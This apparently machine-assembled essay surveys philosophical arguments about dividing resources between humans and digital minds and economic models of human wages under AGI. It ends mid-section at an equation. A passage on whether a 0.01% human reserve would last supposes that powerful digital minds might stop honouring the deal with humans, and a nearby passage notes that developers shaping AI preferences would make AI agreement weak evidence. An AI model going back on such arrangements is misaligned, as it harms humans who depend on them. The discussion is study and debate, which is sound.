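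Nicholas Agar argued that the strength of such beings' claims gives humans a moral reason to oppose creating them. As Shulman and Bostrom report the argument, from his book *Humanity's End* (2010), "posthumans" might have some combination of greater moral status, greater power and more potential for well-being. Once they existed, they would have the dominant claim to scarce resources, and we might have to transfer everything to them. Our reason to oppose their creation may be only "human-relative", meaning it applies to us because we are human and need not persuade an impartial observer.

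Anyone who thinks it good to create new happy lives will reply that refusing to create the best ones would be an enormous loss. Agar's argument also works only if everybody refrains, since a single company or government could create the digital minds. Agar accepts that their claims would then take priority over humans' claims, so the argument offers humans no defence if someone goes ahead.

### Giving priority to the worse off

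Prioritarians hold that a gain in welfare matters more the worse off the recipient is. They apply a function that flattens out, such as the square root, to each person's welfare before adding it up. If a human has a welfare of 1 and a digital mind has 100, the square root makes a small gain to the human count ten times as much as an equal gain to the digital mind. On this view, the human should get the next unit of resources unless the digital mind would turn it into more than ten times as much welfare.

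Digital minds would not always be better off than humans. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to favor deleting "obsolete" minds and running newer ones on the same hardware. A mind that could live for centuries but faces deletion after a week may be worse off than almost any human, and a prioritarian would then put it first.

Prioritarianism protects humans even less when a planner can replace them. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, supposes that the resources for one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times the human's welfare. Replacing the human with them raises total welfare from 1 to 1,000. If we give priority to the worse off by adding up square roots of welfare instead, the total rises from 1 to 100, so replacing the human is still an improvement. The planner can repeat the exchange until no humans are left. Hong finds that maximising average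 welfare has the same result. So does a view that ignores all welfare above the best human level, because ten lives at that level are better than one.

His solution is to give priority to groups. Let x_h and x_s be the percentages of all resources that go to humans and to super-beneficiaries. The functions w_h and w_s convert these into each group's total welfare, and g is a function that flattens out. The goodness of the outcome is

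O = g(w_s(x_s)) + g(w_h(x_h)).

Suppose super-beneficiaries get 1,000 times as much welfare from each unit of resources, and g is the square root. The planner then maximises √(1000 × x_s) + √x_h, where x_s and x_h are the percentages of resources that go to super-beneficiaries and humans. The total is highest when x_s is 1,000 times x_h, because shifting a little to either side then gains nothing, so humans get about 0.1%. Further gains to the super-beneficiaries add less as the group gets richer, so eventually replacing another human makes the outcome worse.

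| Function g | Human share if super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient | If they are 10,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| w (no priority) | 0% | 0% |
| √w | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| ln w | 50% | 50% |
| −1/w | 97% | 99% |

Hong discusses the square root and the logarithm, and the other two rows follow from the same formula. The human share depends on how quickly g flattens out. The theory does not specify this, so the share can be almost anything.

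The human share also depends on what counts as a group, and this seems to be the strongest objection. If g is the logarithm, every group gets an equal share, whatever its size. If humans were one group and each of 99 kinds of digital mind were another, humans would get 1%. If we instead counted 200 human nations as separate groups and all digital minds as one, humans would get 99.5%. Neither count is obviously wrong, since Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's.

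Hong suggests that the relevant groups are those that help to explain vast differences in well-being, which would include humans and super-beneficiaries. He adds that we can't identify the right groups without consulting our judgments about which redistributions are better. Relying on these judgments rules out absurd groups, such as everyone whose surname begins with K. But it also means that we need some idea of what humans deserve before we can use the theory to work out their share, so the theory can't do much to persuade someone who doubts that humans deserve one.

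Hong also wants to deny that we should create super-beneficiaries. He therefore treats two populations as incomparable if they contain different groups, so that adding a new group never makes the world better. He admits that adding one never makes the world worse either, even when the new group forms through oppression.

### Ownership and bargaining

Theories based on rights usually leave property with its current owners. If humans own everything when digital minds arrive, they can keep all of it except what they choose to give away or trade. But many of these theories base rights on an ability, such as the ability to deliberate about what to do, rather than on species. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) combines this view with the prediction that AI systems will soon deliberate consciously at least as well as humans. If both are true, such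 systems deserve at least equal rights. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists economic rights that digital people might have, including rights to wages, property and contracts. If they had these rights, humans would keep what they own today, but digital minds would own what they earned.

Ownership can also come with duties to help. The Arb Research writer mentions a paper arguing that contractualism, usually classed as non-utilitarian, demands as much giving as utilitarianism does. The writer guesses that humans would still not have to give everything to super-beneficiaries, because super-beneficiaries are unlikely to die or suffer seriously without it. This reason applies less to digital minds that will be deleted unless they can pay for their hardware.

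Contractarians ask what terms the parties would agree to, given what each could get without an agreement. Suppose humans and digital minds can produce 100 units by cooperating. If they don't cooperate, humans will have 40 and digital minds 10. The gain from cooperating is 50 units, and if they split it evenly, humans end up with 65. Now suppose digital minds become able to produce 85 units alone, and humans only 5. If cooperation still produces 100 units, the gain is only 10, and splitting it evenly leaves humans with a total of 10.

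Humans would therefore do well while they have power and badly once they lose it, regardless of anyone's capacity for welfare. Shulman and Bostrom think this view comes "perilously close to 'might makes right'". It also gives no guidance to someone who wants to help the vulnerable, whether they are powerless digital minds today or powerless humans later.

### Favouring one's own kind

Many people would say that humans are entitled to favour other humans simply because they are human. Similarly, states generally give more welfare support to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners. If a species may also favour its own members, humans could keep most resources even if digital minds would benefit more from them and mattered just as much.

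Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy, and warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify oppressing other humans. *It's OK to be biased towards humans* argues that racism and sexism are bad because they diminish the dignity of other humans, and that a theory of moral worth shouldn't be simpler than the values it describes. Someone who holds this view can consistently oppose racism and favour humans, but the view doesn't explain why only humans should have dignity.

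The usual explanation for human priority is that humans have special capacities, such as reason or emotional depth. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it "suspiciously convenient" to think that humans have crossed the one threshold that matters most. If our greater sophistication gives us priority over ants, a more sophisticated AI system might have priority over us. Shulman and Bostrom call a being with superhuman moral status a "super-patient". Its interests would count for more than equally strong human interests, so it could have a greater claim to resources even if it gained no more welfare from them. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong agree that common principles threaten human priority, but one is tempted to give up that priority and the other would rather revise the principles.

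On another view, partiality depends on relationships, and we owe more to family, friends and fellow members of a community than to strangers. But someone may know a digital assistant or colleague better than most humans on the other side of the world, so this view would not always favour humans. Any priority for humans may also be temporary. According to Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, the philosopher Jeff Sebo allows humans to put themselves first partly because our species is still at an early stage of its development, but thinks we might have a duty to devote most of our resources to nonhumans once we can do so sustainably.

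*Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) gives a formula for partiality, in which each agent should maximise the sum of c × w over all beings, where w is a being's well-being and c is its connectedness to the agent. Connectedness is the share of the agent's identity that the being carries. Beings that carry the same piece of information split its contribution to connectedness.

For example, suppose your identity consists of two equally large pieces of information. One is a set of memories you share with a friend. The other is knowledge of English, which you share with the same friend and a million AI systems. You and the friend divide the credit for the memories, so the friend's connectedness to you is about 0.25. Each AI system gets about a millionth of the credit for English, so its connectedness is about 0.0000005. A gain in the friend's well-being matters 500,000 times as much to you as an equal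 gain in one AI system's. If the AI systems doubled in number, each would matter half as much. Copying therefore weakens each copy's claim, whereas under the utilitarian planner it let digital minds take everything from humans.

*Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* objects that similarity has no moral importance of its own, yet this formula would give you more reason to help someone because they shared your favourite colour. It also argues that, under the formula, if one person were being tortured, creating a million copies in the same state would hardly make things worse, because they would divide the same credit among them. The second objection is especially serious for digital minds, which might suffer in identical copies. Even someone who accepts the formula can't rely on it to protect humanity, because an AI system that shares years of memories with you would count for more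 than a foreign stranger.

### Who gets a basic income?

Shulman and Bostrom's clearest example of a problem for non-utilitarians is a universal basic income, which governments might pay if AI put most humans out of work. The example requires only taxation and a rule against discriminating between recipients. Shulman and Bostrom give no figures. Suppose, for illustration, that the budget is twice what it costs to support 8 billion people, that the state pays every human and every digital mind the same amount, and that there are a million digital minds at first, with their number doubling every month.

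| Month | Digital recipients | Payment to each recipient (human upkeep = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 2.00 |
| 6 | 64 million | 1.98 |
| 10 | 1.0 billion | 1.77 |
| 12 | 4.1 billion | 1.32 |
| 13 | 8.2 billion | 0.99 |
| 16 | 66 billion | 0.22 |
| 20 | 1,049 billion | 0.015 |

The programme seems affordable for most of the first year, but in month 13 the number of digital recipients passes 8 billion and the payment falls below human upkeep. Ten times as much money would delay this only until month 18, and a thousand times as much only until month 24.

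In practice, the number of digital minds can't keep doubling unless someone builds the hardware, but the payments could help finance it. If a digital mind's upkeep is 1/120 of a human's, as in the earlier energy example, even the payment in month 20 is almost twice what the mind needs. Its owner, or the mind itself, would have money left over to make another copy.

The Arb Research writer objects that non-discrimination doesn't require equal payments. Many countries give disabled people benefits that others don't receive, and few people consider this unfair. The state could therefore pay everyone what their upkeep costs. With the same budget, this would fully support 8 billion humans and up to 960 billion digital minds. This is a good objection to assuming equal payments, but it would extend the programme by only seven months, because the digital population would pass 960 billion in month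 20.

When the state can't afford to support everyone, some must go without. If it tries to sustain as much life as possible with its money, it will support digital minds, because they cost less. If it guarantees human upkeep first, the remaining money won't keep every digital mind running. This guarantee doesn't reduce the shortage, but makes digital minds bear it. It also treats them worse than humans, even though they may have the same moral status and would benefit more from the money.

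The alternative is to limit copying. A similar limit on human births would violate reproductive liberty, but Shulman and Bostrom doubt that we would insist on that liberty if humans could reproduce as easily as software. They imagine a reactor that turns garden debris into a baby every few minutes. A society with this technology would probably restrict its use before the children bankrupted the welfare system. It might set quotas, or require prospective parents to deposit enough money to meet each child's needs. Such limits seem easier to defend than ranking humans first, because the same rule could apply to anyone able to reproduce that fast.

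Voting raises the same problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that "one AI instance, one vote" would give the most power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. In the example, digital minds would outnumber humans from month 13 and could change the rules for benefits and property. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes copies could be required to share their vote with them. The original million digital minds and their copies would then have a million votes in total, however many copies they made.

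### Reserving 0.01% for humans

Shulman and Bostrom's proposed compromise gives 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A total utilitarian would consider this about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that an ordinary human might find it "90+%" as desirable as humans having everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. The Arb Research writer complains that they don't explain how they got the 90+% figure.

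If total resources grow ten-billion-fold, the 0.01% that the compromise gives humans is a million times what humanity has today. If welfare grows with the logarithm of resources, humans get ln(1,000,000) / ln(10,000,000,000), or 60%, of the welfare gain over today that they would get from having everything. If welfare levels off, for instance as 1 − 1/c, where c is a person's resources as a multiple of today's, they get nearly 100%. If welfare grows in proportion to resources, they get only 0.01%.

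The 90% claim therefore requires human welfare to flatten out faster than a logarithm, unless total resources grow by a factor of at least 10^40. If they grew only ten-thousand-fold, a 0.01% share would leave humans exactly as rich as they are now.

It is hard to say which curve is right. An extra house does little for someone who already has ten, which suggests that welfare levels off as resources grow. But the Arb Research writer points out that Bostrom raised a doubt about this in an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste*, because advanced technology might offer humans new ways to reach very high well-being that use a lot of resources. For people who also care about how many humans there are, a reserve that could support a million times as many humans is much worse than one that could support ten billion times as many.

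Humans might accept the deal even at 60%, because keeping everything may not be a realistic alternative. Suppose their alternative is a gamble in which they get either everything or nothing more than they have today. With the logarithm, the deal is better unless they have more than a 60% chance of winning. If losing would mean extinction, they should want even better odds before gambling.

### Whether the deal would last, and whether it is fair

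Shulman and Bostrom recommend the compromise partly to hedge against moral error and partly to avoid conflict. They recognise that keeping it may be harder than making it. Once digital minds hold most of the power, they have less reason to fear a conflict with humans, and a digital mind that wanted to maximise total welfare would see humans using resources that could support many more happy minds. As a safeguard, they suggest creating digital minds so that a large majority live well and want to preserve the arrangement, including when they design their successors.

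AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) objects that under the proposal "AIs get the cosmos and humans get to live in a terrarium". Humans would still be very rich if resources grew ten-billion-fold, but the essay's other objection is harder to answer. It argues that people can't control the future precisely enough to choose the exact division. They may have to choose between making human survival safer and making a vast population of happy AIs more likely, and the essay predicts that utilitarians would choose the AIs. The figures in the compromise support this. A simple total utilitarian gives up only 0.01% of the possible value by reserving a share for humans. By the same reasoning, they would refuse to protect humans if doing so reduced the chance of the digital future by more than about one part in ten thousand. The proposal is therefore more secure if its supporters also value humans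 for other reasons.

Shulman and Bostrom judge whether the arrangement is fair using two principles from an earlier paper by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The principle of substrate non-discrimination says that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on chips. The principle of ontogeny non-discrimination says the same of two such beings that differ only in how they came into existence. The Arb Research writer considers the first principle badly named, because someone can accept it and still deny digital minds any moral status by claiming that only biological neurons can produce consciousness.

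Neither principle requires equal incomes, just as humans of equal moral status own very different amounts today. Shulman and Bostrom compare the human reserve to societies' protection of minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. They also note that many digital minds would be so unlike us that we might owe them different things.

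An exact digital copy of a human brain is a harder case because, under the two principles, it has the same moral status as the original. We can't exclude it from the reserve merely because it runs on a computer or began as a copy. But if every copy gets a full share, the reserve will run out. A million copies of each of today's 8 billion humans would reduce an equal share to what people have now. One possible answer is to divide the reserve among everyone who exists when the deal begins, including any digital minds, and to make later copies and children live on their creators' portions. This would satisfy both principles, but the reserve would no longer be only for humans.

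It may also be wrong to design digital minds to agree to all this. Many people would object to parents who genetically engineered their children to be content with less. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between the cases. Programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, so there may be no natural default to leave alone. Programmers might also be able to add respect for human holdings without creating the inner conflict that an engineered child could suffer.

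Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, are more pessimistic. They argue that if AI systems merit moral consideration, it will be extremely difficult to keep them from threatening humanity without also mistreating them. The most obvious solution is not to create such systems, but they doubt this is realistic. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the pressure on developers to shape AI systems' preferences and stated beliefs so that awkward questions about moral status seem less important. If a company had trained its digital minds to say that 0.01% for humans was fair, or that they wanted nothing for themselves, their agreement to a division would be very weak evidence that it was fair.

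## What happens to human wages when machines can do the work?

Most adults today live on wages. Among economists who have modelled an economy where machines can do every job, some expect human wages to fall below what people need to live on, while others think wages could grow faster than ever before. Their equations are mostly similar, and they disagree because they make a few different assumptions about what machines can replace and what remains scarce.

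### Machine labour and the price of computers

Hanson's production function is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ,

where Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, from factories to education. Because the formula multiplies the inputs, having more of one makes the others more productive. An accountant with a better computer adds more to output than before.

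He then lets machines do human jobs as well as assist with them. Labour becomes L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines intelligent enough to do a human's job. Because the two are added, one unit of machine labour exactly replaces one unit of human labour.

Machine workers appear only when someone can profit from building them. An investor who buys a computer needs it to earn interest on the purchase price. It must also make up for its own loss of value, because an identical computer will be cheaper next year. In equilibrium, a computer that costs P therefore earns

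(I + d) × P

a year, where I is the interest rate and d is the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson assumes that prices halve every two years, which makes d about 35%. At an interest rate of 5%, a machine worker that costs $100,000 would have to earn about $40,000 a year.

If humans earn $30,000 a year, nobody builds machine workers until the price of one falls to about $75,000. Before that, computers serve only as tools, and the human wage is α × Y/H, so it rises in step with output per person. Afterward, investors add machine workers whenever a worker earns more than the annual cost of owning a machine, (I + d) × P, and their competition holds the wage at that level. If the interest rate is steady, the wage then falls as fast as computer prices, and a wage of $30,000 would be below $1,000 ten years later. This holds whether a company owns the machine or the machine works off the debt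 from its construction, since the investor has to recover the cost from its earnings.

For his numerical example, Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. The human population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology improves by 1%. The growth rate of output before and after machine workers arrive is then

- before: (1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%
- after: (1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%

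Output doubles every 16 years in the first case and every 18 months in the second. In the first case, falling computer prices affect only the small part of production that computers do, with an exponent of 0.02. In the second, they also affect labour, and the combined exponent is 0.27. The denominator also shrinks, because investors can accumulate labour as they accumulate factories.

Hanson calls these parameters conservative, and growth is much faster in a variant where technology improves with production experience. But the model also assumes that capital never wears out and that factories can produce any number of machines instantly, which makes growth faster than it would really be. To argue that such growth is plausible, Hanson extrapolated from economic history. His median prediction was that the world economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025. It has not done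 so, but the model does not depend on that date.

The fall in wages also depends on which machines get cheaper. In Trammell and Korinek's simplified version of the model, technical progress improves both tools and machine workers, and the human wage falls towards zero. When they assume instead that progress improves only the tools and a machine worker costs as much as ever, the machine workforce grows no faster than output and the wage levels off.

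### Jobs that only humans can do

The analysis so far assumes that machines can take any job. Hanson also considers what happens if some jobs stay human, perhaps because customers see status in being served by a real person. He supposes that the exponent on human labour falls from 0.25 to 0.05 rather than to zero. Growth is then about 31% a year, and output doubles every 27 months.

Wages rise with output in this case because humans receive a constant 5% of it. As the economy grows, customers spend more on human services, but investors can't produce more human workers to meet the demand. The extra money goes to a workforce that grows by only 1.5% a year, so pay per worker rises by nearly 30% a year. If the human share dropped from 25% to 5% overnight, wages would fall by 80%, but wage growth at that rate would reverse the loss in less than six years.

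*What remains scarce after AGI* (2026) is an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work humans can. It opens with one candidate for what will stay scarce, the "relational sector", which is work where contact with a person is part of what the customer pays for. For human workers to keep their share of income this way, customers would have to keep spending the same fraction of their income on human work, however rich they become and however good the machines are.

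In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that a society might reserve for humans even after machines can do it, such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers. They give two reasons why such jobs might not stay reserved. If AI judges proved fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify leaving cases to humans. And a robot priest might become so lifelike that nobody could tell it from a human.

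Limits on automation also reduce output. In one simulation, a planner slows automation after year 14 to make wages grow as fast as possible, and wages then grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first but eventually amounts to almost everything the economy could have produced, so people have more and more to gain by breaking the limits.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, doubts that any job is beyond machines. He imagines an AI system that matches the world's best therapists, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour. If enough computing power can make up for the missing human touch, replacing a therapist is possible, though expensive, and therapists' wages can't rise above the cost of replacing them. This argument is more convincing for medicine, where patients mainly want to get better, than for a wedding or a football match. Someone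 who wants a human priest may place no value on a machine, even one that does the job better. Wages would rise as Hanson describes only if the market for work that people want done by humans were large enough.

### Comparative advantage and the ceiling on pay

A common reply to fears about wages is that humans will always have some work because of comparative advantage, the principle that total output is highest when each producer does the work for which it gives up the least. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a post on an economics blog, gives an example. One unit of computing power could produce $1,000 of value in an hour of a doctor's work, or $2,000 in an hour of an electrical engineer's. A human doctor produces $200 in an hour. The AI is five times as productive as the human doctor, but using it for medicine means giving up $2,000 of engineering, so the human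 keeps the job.

The argument from comparative advantage is correct, and it applies even if machines are better at everything. But as a comment on *AGI will not make labor worthless* points out, it shows who should do which task, "not what anyone gets paid". Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, adds that someone can always "create" a job by agreeing to work for almost nothing.

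The doctor's wage depends on the price of computing power. In the example, a unit is worth $2,000 because there is not enough to do both jobs. If companies can build more, they will do so as long as another unit earns more than it costs, which brings the price down towards the cost. One unit gives a clinic as much as five hours of a human doctor's time, so the clinic won't pay more for an hour than a fifth of the price of a unit. That limit is $100 when a unit costs $500, and $10 when it costs $50. The doctor has a comparative advantage in medicine throughout, and can keep working if she accepts the pay.

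Noahpinion answers the objection that computing power will become very cheap by arguing that abundant AI makes society richer, which raises the demand for AI, so the value of its best use keeps rising "without limit". Restrepo's model contradicts this. As computing power accumulates, total output keeps growing, but the output from each extra unit of computing power falls and then settles at a constant. Wages also settle at a constant. If replicating someone's work takes 1,000 units of computing power, and each unit adds $20 to output, that person earns $20,000 however large the economy becomes.

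Restrepo also explains why humans and machines don't specialise in different jobs. If only humans did some essential task, output of it would stay roughly fixed while everything else multiplied, and it would soon hold back the whole economy. It would then be worth using machines for that task too. Similarly, when a very large country trades with a small one, the large country may produce both goods, and its costs then set the price at which the small one sells.

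Some work might stay human in his model, but only because it is not essential to growth. His examples of such "supplementary" work include hospitality, crafts and live performance. People who do it earn less than the cost of replacing them, since otherwise employers would automate it. So their pay does not rise with output, even if their jobs are secure.

The 2026 introduction to the Noahpinion post says that the optimistic case depends on limits that apply to AI and not to humans, and it favours laws restricting the land and energy data centres can use. With a binding limit on computing power, a unit might still cost $2,000, and the doctor could earn up to the full $200. Comparative advantage is therefore a better argument for such a law than for expecting good wages without one. If the scarce input is energy, which humans also need, humans and AI compete for it directly.

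### What a wage can buy

Wages can fall in dollars without making anyone poorer, because machines also make goods cheaper. If a machine that can replace a worker costs $100 a day and a meal costs $5, the worker can earn at most $100 a day, which buys 20 meals.

| | Ceiling on the daily wage | Price of a meal | Meals per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $100 | $5 | 20 |
| Replacement cost falls tenfold, food prices halve | $10 | $2.50 | 4 |
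| Replacement cost falls tenfold, food gets 20 times cheaper | $10 | $0.25 | 40 |

In the second row the wage buys a fifth as much food as before, and in the third it buys twice as much. The outcome depends on whether the things workers buy get cheaper faster than the machines that can replace those workers.

Restrepo argues that workers as a group cannot lose, provided that labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs. Imagine that a representative group of workers moves to a zone without AGI, where they produce everything as people did before and earn their old wages. In an efficient market, moving them can't increase total output, so they must already be adding at least that much where they are. Total wages are therefore at least as high as before AGI. In the food example, workers whose wages bought only four meals could go back to the old way of farming and eat 20.

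That escape requires farmland. If data centres or solar farms can outbid the workers for it, the workers can't return to the old methods, and the outcome in the second row becomes possible. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails when production needs other finite resources. He thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AGI could help expand the supply of land and energy.

Under this argument, individuals can also lose much of their income. A surgeon earns a high wage today partly because few people can do the work. If machines can do it, the surgeon's wage falls to the cost of doing the surgery by machine, even though total wages have risen.

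### When full automation raises or lowers wages

Wages might be higher under full automation than they were before it. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the economist Trammell defines full automation as the point at which machines can produce everything people consume, with inputs that cost less than today's human labour. In almost every economic model, this would greatly raise output and greatly reduce labour's share of it. Total wages are output multiplied by that share. If output rises a hundredfold, a fall in the share from 60% to 6% would leave total wages ten times higher, while a fall to 0.3% would halve them.

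Which happens depends on two properties of the economy. The first is whether more machines make each human worker more productive or replace humans unit for unit. The second is returns to scale, meaning how much output grows when labour and capital both double. Returns are constant if output also doubles. They are decreasing if it grows by less, for instance because everyone must share the same land, and increasing if it grows by more, perhaps because a larger economy allows more specialisation.

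| Returns to scale | Machines still complement humans a little | Machines replace humans perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | Wages may rise or fall | Wages fall |
| Constant | Wages rise | Wages may rise or fall |
| Increasing | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Trammell's example functions show how large the differences can be. Let M be the effective quantity of machines, and let human labour, L, equal one unit.

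| Output | Wage when M = 100 | Wage when M = 10,000 | Human share of output when M = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (√M + √L)² | 11 | 101 | 1% |
| M + L | 1 | 1 | 0.01% |
| √(M + L) | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.005% |

The human share drops almost to zero in every row, but the wage rises about ninefold in the first, stays the same in the second and falls by nine-tenths in the third.

The middle row is the least intuitive. Trammell argues that your wage need not be low even if a robot can do your job with a kilowatt-hour of electricity, because that kilowatt-hour would then produce a great deal of value and the power plant's owner could charge a lot for it. Adding robots is like adding people, so if tools and factories multiply at the same rate, each worker is as productive as before. Wages even rise if robots take a lot of capital to build compared with ordinary tools, because investors then put more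 of the extra output into tools that help humans and robots alike.

This reply assumes constant returns. Trammell thinks they are a reasonable approximation for now, because owners of natural resources receive only a small share of today's output. Barnett is more concerned with a much larger future economy. He points out that productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Technological growth must therefore slow eventually, and once it does, fixed resources will bring decreasing returns. The two positions are compatible, because returns could be roughly constant today and still decrease in an economy thousands of times larger.

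Barnett also thinks wages could fall much sooner if machine workers multiplied faster than the equipment they use. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the US railway network would take a lot of planning and many permits. He guesses there is about a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100 years. These personal estimates don't come from his model, and they already allow for the chance that technical progress, regulation or a preference for human workers will keep wages up.

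Trammell describes another way for wages to fall, which he thinks economists tend to overlook. It can happen even with constant returns and some complementarity. If investors can put capital either into tools for human workers or into production that needs no humans, they will move it out of the tools when human-free production improves. In a simple version of his model, where output from human work is the square root of tools times labour, a tenfold improvement in human-free production cuts the capital that assists humans to a hundredth of its previous level and wages to a tenth. But if the tools that assist humans improve at the same rate, wages rise.

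### The path to full automation

Employers will probably not automate every job at once, and Hanson also models a case in which computers take over jobs one at a time, starting with those where humans have the smallest advantage. Each computer replaces people in one job but makes the remaining human jobs more valuable, so wages can rise for a long time before they fall. The transition itself might be short. Suppose jobs are ranked by the size of the human advantage, and that advantage is three times as large three-quarters of the way up the ranking as it is a quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per human grows by 22% a year, machines could go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years.

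Korinek and Suh divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Automation moves up the ranking, and only humans can do the tasks above its current limit. Those tasks remain valuable because the tasks complement one another. But as machines take over more tasks, displaced workers crowd into the rest.

The result depends on a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. If φ is the fraction of tasks that machines can do, K is capital and L is labour, human labour stays scarce as long as

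K/L > φ/(1 − φ).

With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, humans keep their advantage until machines can do about 91% of tasks. With 100 units, they keep it until machines can do 99%. Beyond those levels, there are too few human-only tasks to occupy everyone, so some people do the same work as machines, and both earn the same.

Wages may start to fall before that point, and quickly. In one illustration with ten units of capital per unit of labour, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks. They then drop by about 85%, mostly as the share of tasks machines can do rises from 83% to 91%.

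Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In the first, the list of human tasks is endless and machines take over 1% of the remaining ones each year. Output grows at about 2% a year and wages keep up. In the second, machines can do everything after 20 years, and wages rise slightly before collapsing. In the third, full automation takes only five years, and wages collapse after about three. The last scenario starts with a burst of automation that leaves some tasks to humans. Wages collapse at first but begin to rise again around year nine, when capital catches up with automation.

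Wages can recover from a collapse even under full automation if machines also do research, because better technology can raise the productivity of everything, including human labour. But if production needs an input in fixed supply, wages in the model eventually fall even if tasks for humans never run out.

Trammell disputes how far wages would fall. Korinek and Suh estimate where wages would settle by fitting a formula to today's economy, then letting capital become a perfect substitute for labour while holding one other parameter fixed. Trammell argues that holding a different parameter fixed would be just as reasonable, and that the wage could then be almost anything. He reports that Korinek agreed in discussion that their choice had no particular justification. The scenarios are therefore more useful for showing when wages might start to fall than for predicting how far they would fall.

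What happens to individual workers also depends on what limits automation. Restrepo finds that if computing power is the limit, employers automate gradually, and workers have time to move from one task to the next. Their pay dips and recovers, while total wages keep rising. If software is the limit and computing power is plentiful, employers can automate a task as soon as someone works out how. People whose work nobody can yet automate may earn a large premium for years, then lose it suddenly when machines can do the last of their tasks.

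### The fate of the horses

Pessimists often compare human workers to horses. By official counts, the United States had about 4 million horses and mules in 1840 and roughly 26 million in the late 1910s. Railways spread across the country during that time and increased the demand for horses, because goods still had to get to and from the station. Then cars, lorries and tractors took over the work, and by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules were left.

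Horses never lost their comparative advantage in pulling things, but this didn't protect them once their work was worth less than the cost of keeping them. Noahpinion notes that city land for stables and the human labor of caring for horses had become too expensive, while food was less of a problem because calories had become cheaper. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep some horses, largely for entertainment, and that humans may likewise find work in entertainment, sport and companionship. But nothing in economics guarantees that there will be enough of these jobs for everyone who wants one, or that they will pay well.

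The comparison with horses works as a reply to the claim that comparative advantage guarantees a living, but it is much weaker as a forecast of how many humans there will be. Owners decided how many horses to breed and when to slaughter them, and a horse had only what its owner chose to spend on it. Humans decide for themselves whether to have children. Many own homes, land or shares, and citizens can vote for benefits if their wages fall below what they need to live on. Unlike horses, humans are also customers, and they may choose to pay for human work even when a machine would be cheaper.

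### Why today's labour market can't settle the question

The history of working horses in America also shows that long growth alongside machines doesn't rule out a later decline. By 1910, the number of working horses had been growing for seventy years, with steam engines in use throughout, but it later fell.

The record for human workers looks similarly encouraging. According to Noahpinion, the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, despite decades of automation. People also do far more kinds of work than they did when most were farmers. This is good evidence that automation doesn't always lower wages. But models in which wages eventually collapse also predict that they rise first, so we can't use the long rise to tell whether a collapse will follow.

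Bad news would be just as hard to interpret. If employers hired fewer young people into the jobs that AI does best, that might be the start of a general decline, or it might be one of the temporary dips in Restrepo's gradual transition, when workers are moving out of newly automated tasks. Employment could even stay high while wages collapsed, since people with no other income may go on working for very little.

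Comparing pay in newly automated jobs with the price of computing power would be more informative. In Hanson's model, wages follow output per person until machines can do the job, and then follow the price of the machines. If pay for a job began to fall along with the cost of computing while the rest of the economy grew, that would be much stronger evidence that the price of machines was limiting its workers' wages.

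## When do humans and machines compete for the same scarce resources?

Restrepo's argument that workers as a group cannot lose assumes they have land where they could return to the old way of farming. Machines also need land, for factories, power plants and data centres, and they need energy. If they multiply and outbid humans for both, the cost of staying alive can rise while wages fall.

Korinek's 2018 slides model this competition directly, but they state the main results without proofs. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, explain the reasoning in words. That paper cites a 2017 working paper by Korinek, but no full version of the working paper appears to be public. The slides do give the equations for the simplest case, so readers can check it.

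### Two populations that need upkeep

Economists normally count spending on humans as consumption and spending on machines as investment. Korinek drops this distinction because he treats humans and machines alike as entities that absorb resources and supply labour. Each population grows or shrinks depending on how much its members absorb.

The model applies even if the machines don't want anything, because a company that spends all its machines' earnings on more machines has the same effect on land and energy as digital minds that do this for themselves. Korinek suggests that large technology companies already behave somewhat like this, since they accumulate wealth and spend heavily on improving themselves while their shareholders have little control. He also applies the model to humans who enhance themselves with technology.

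In the simplest version, output is

Y = T^α × (A_h × L_h + A_m × L_m)^(1−α).

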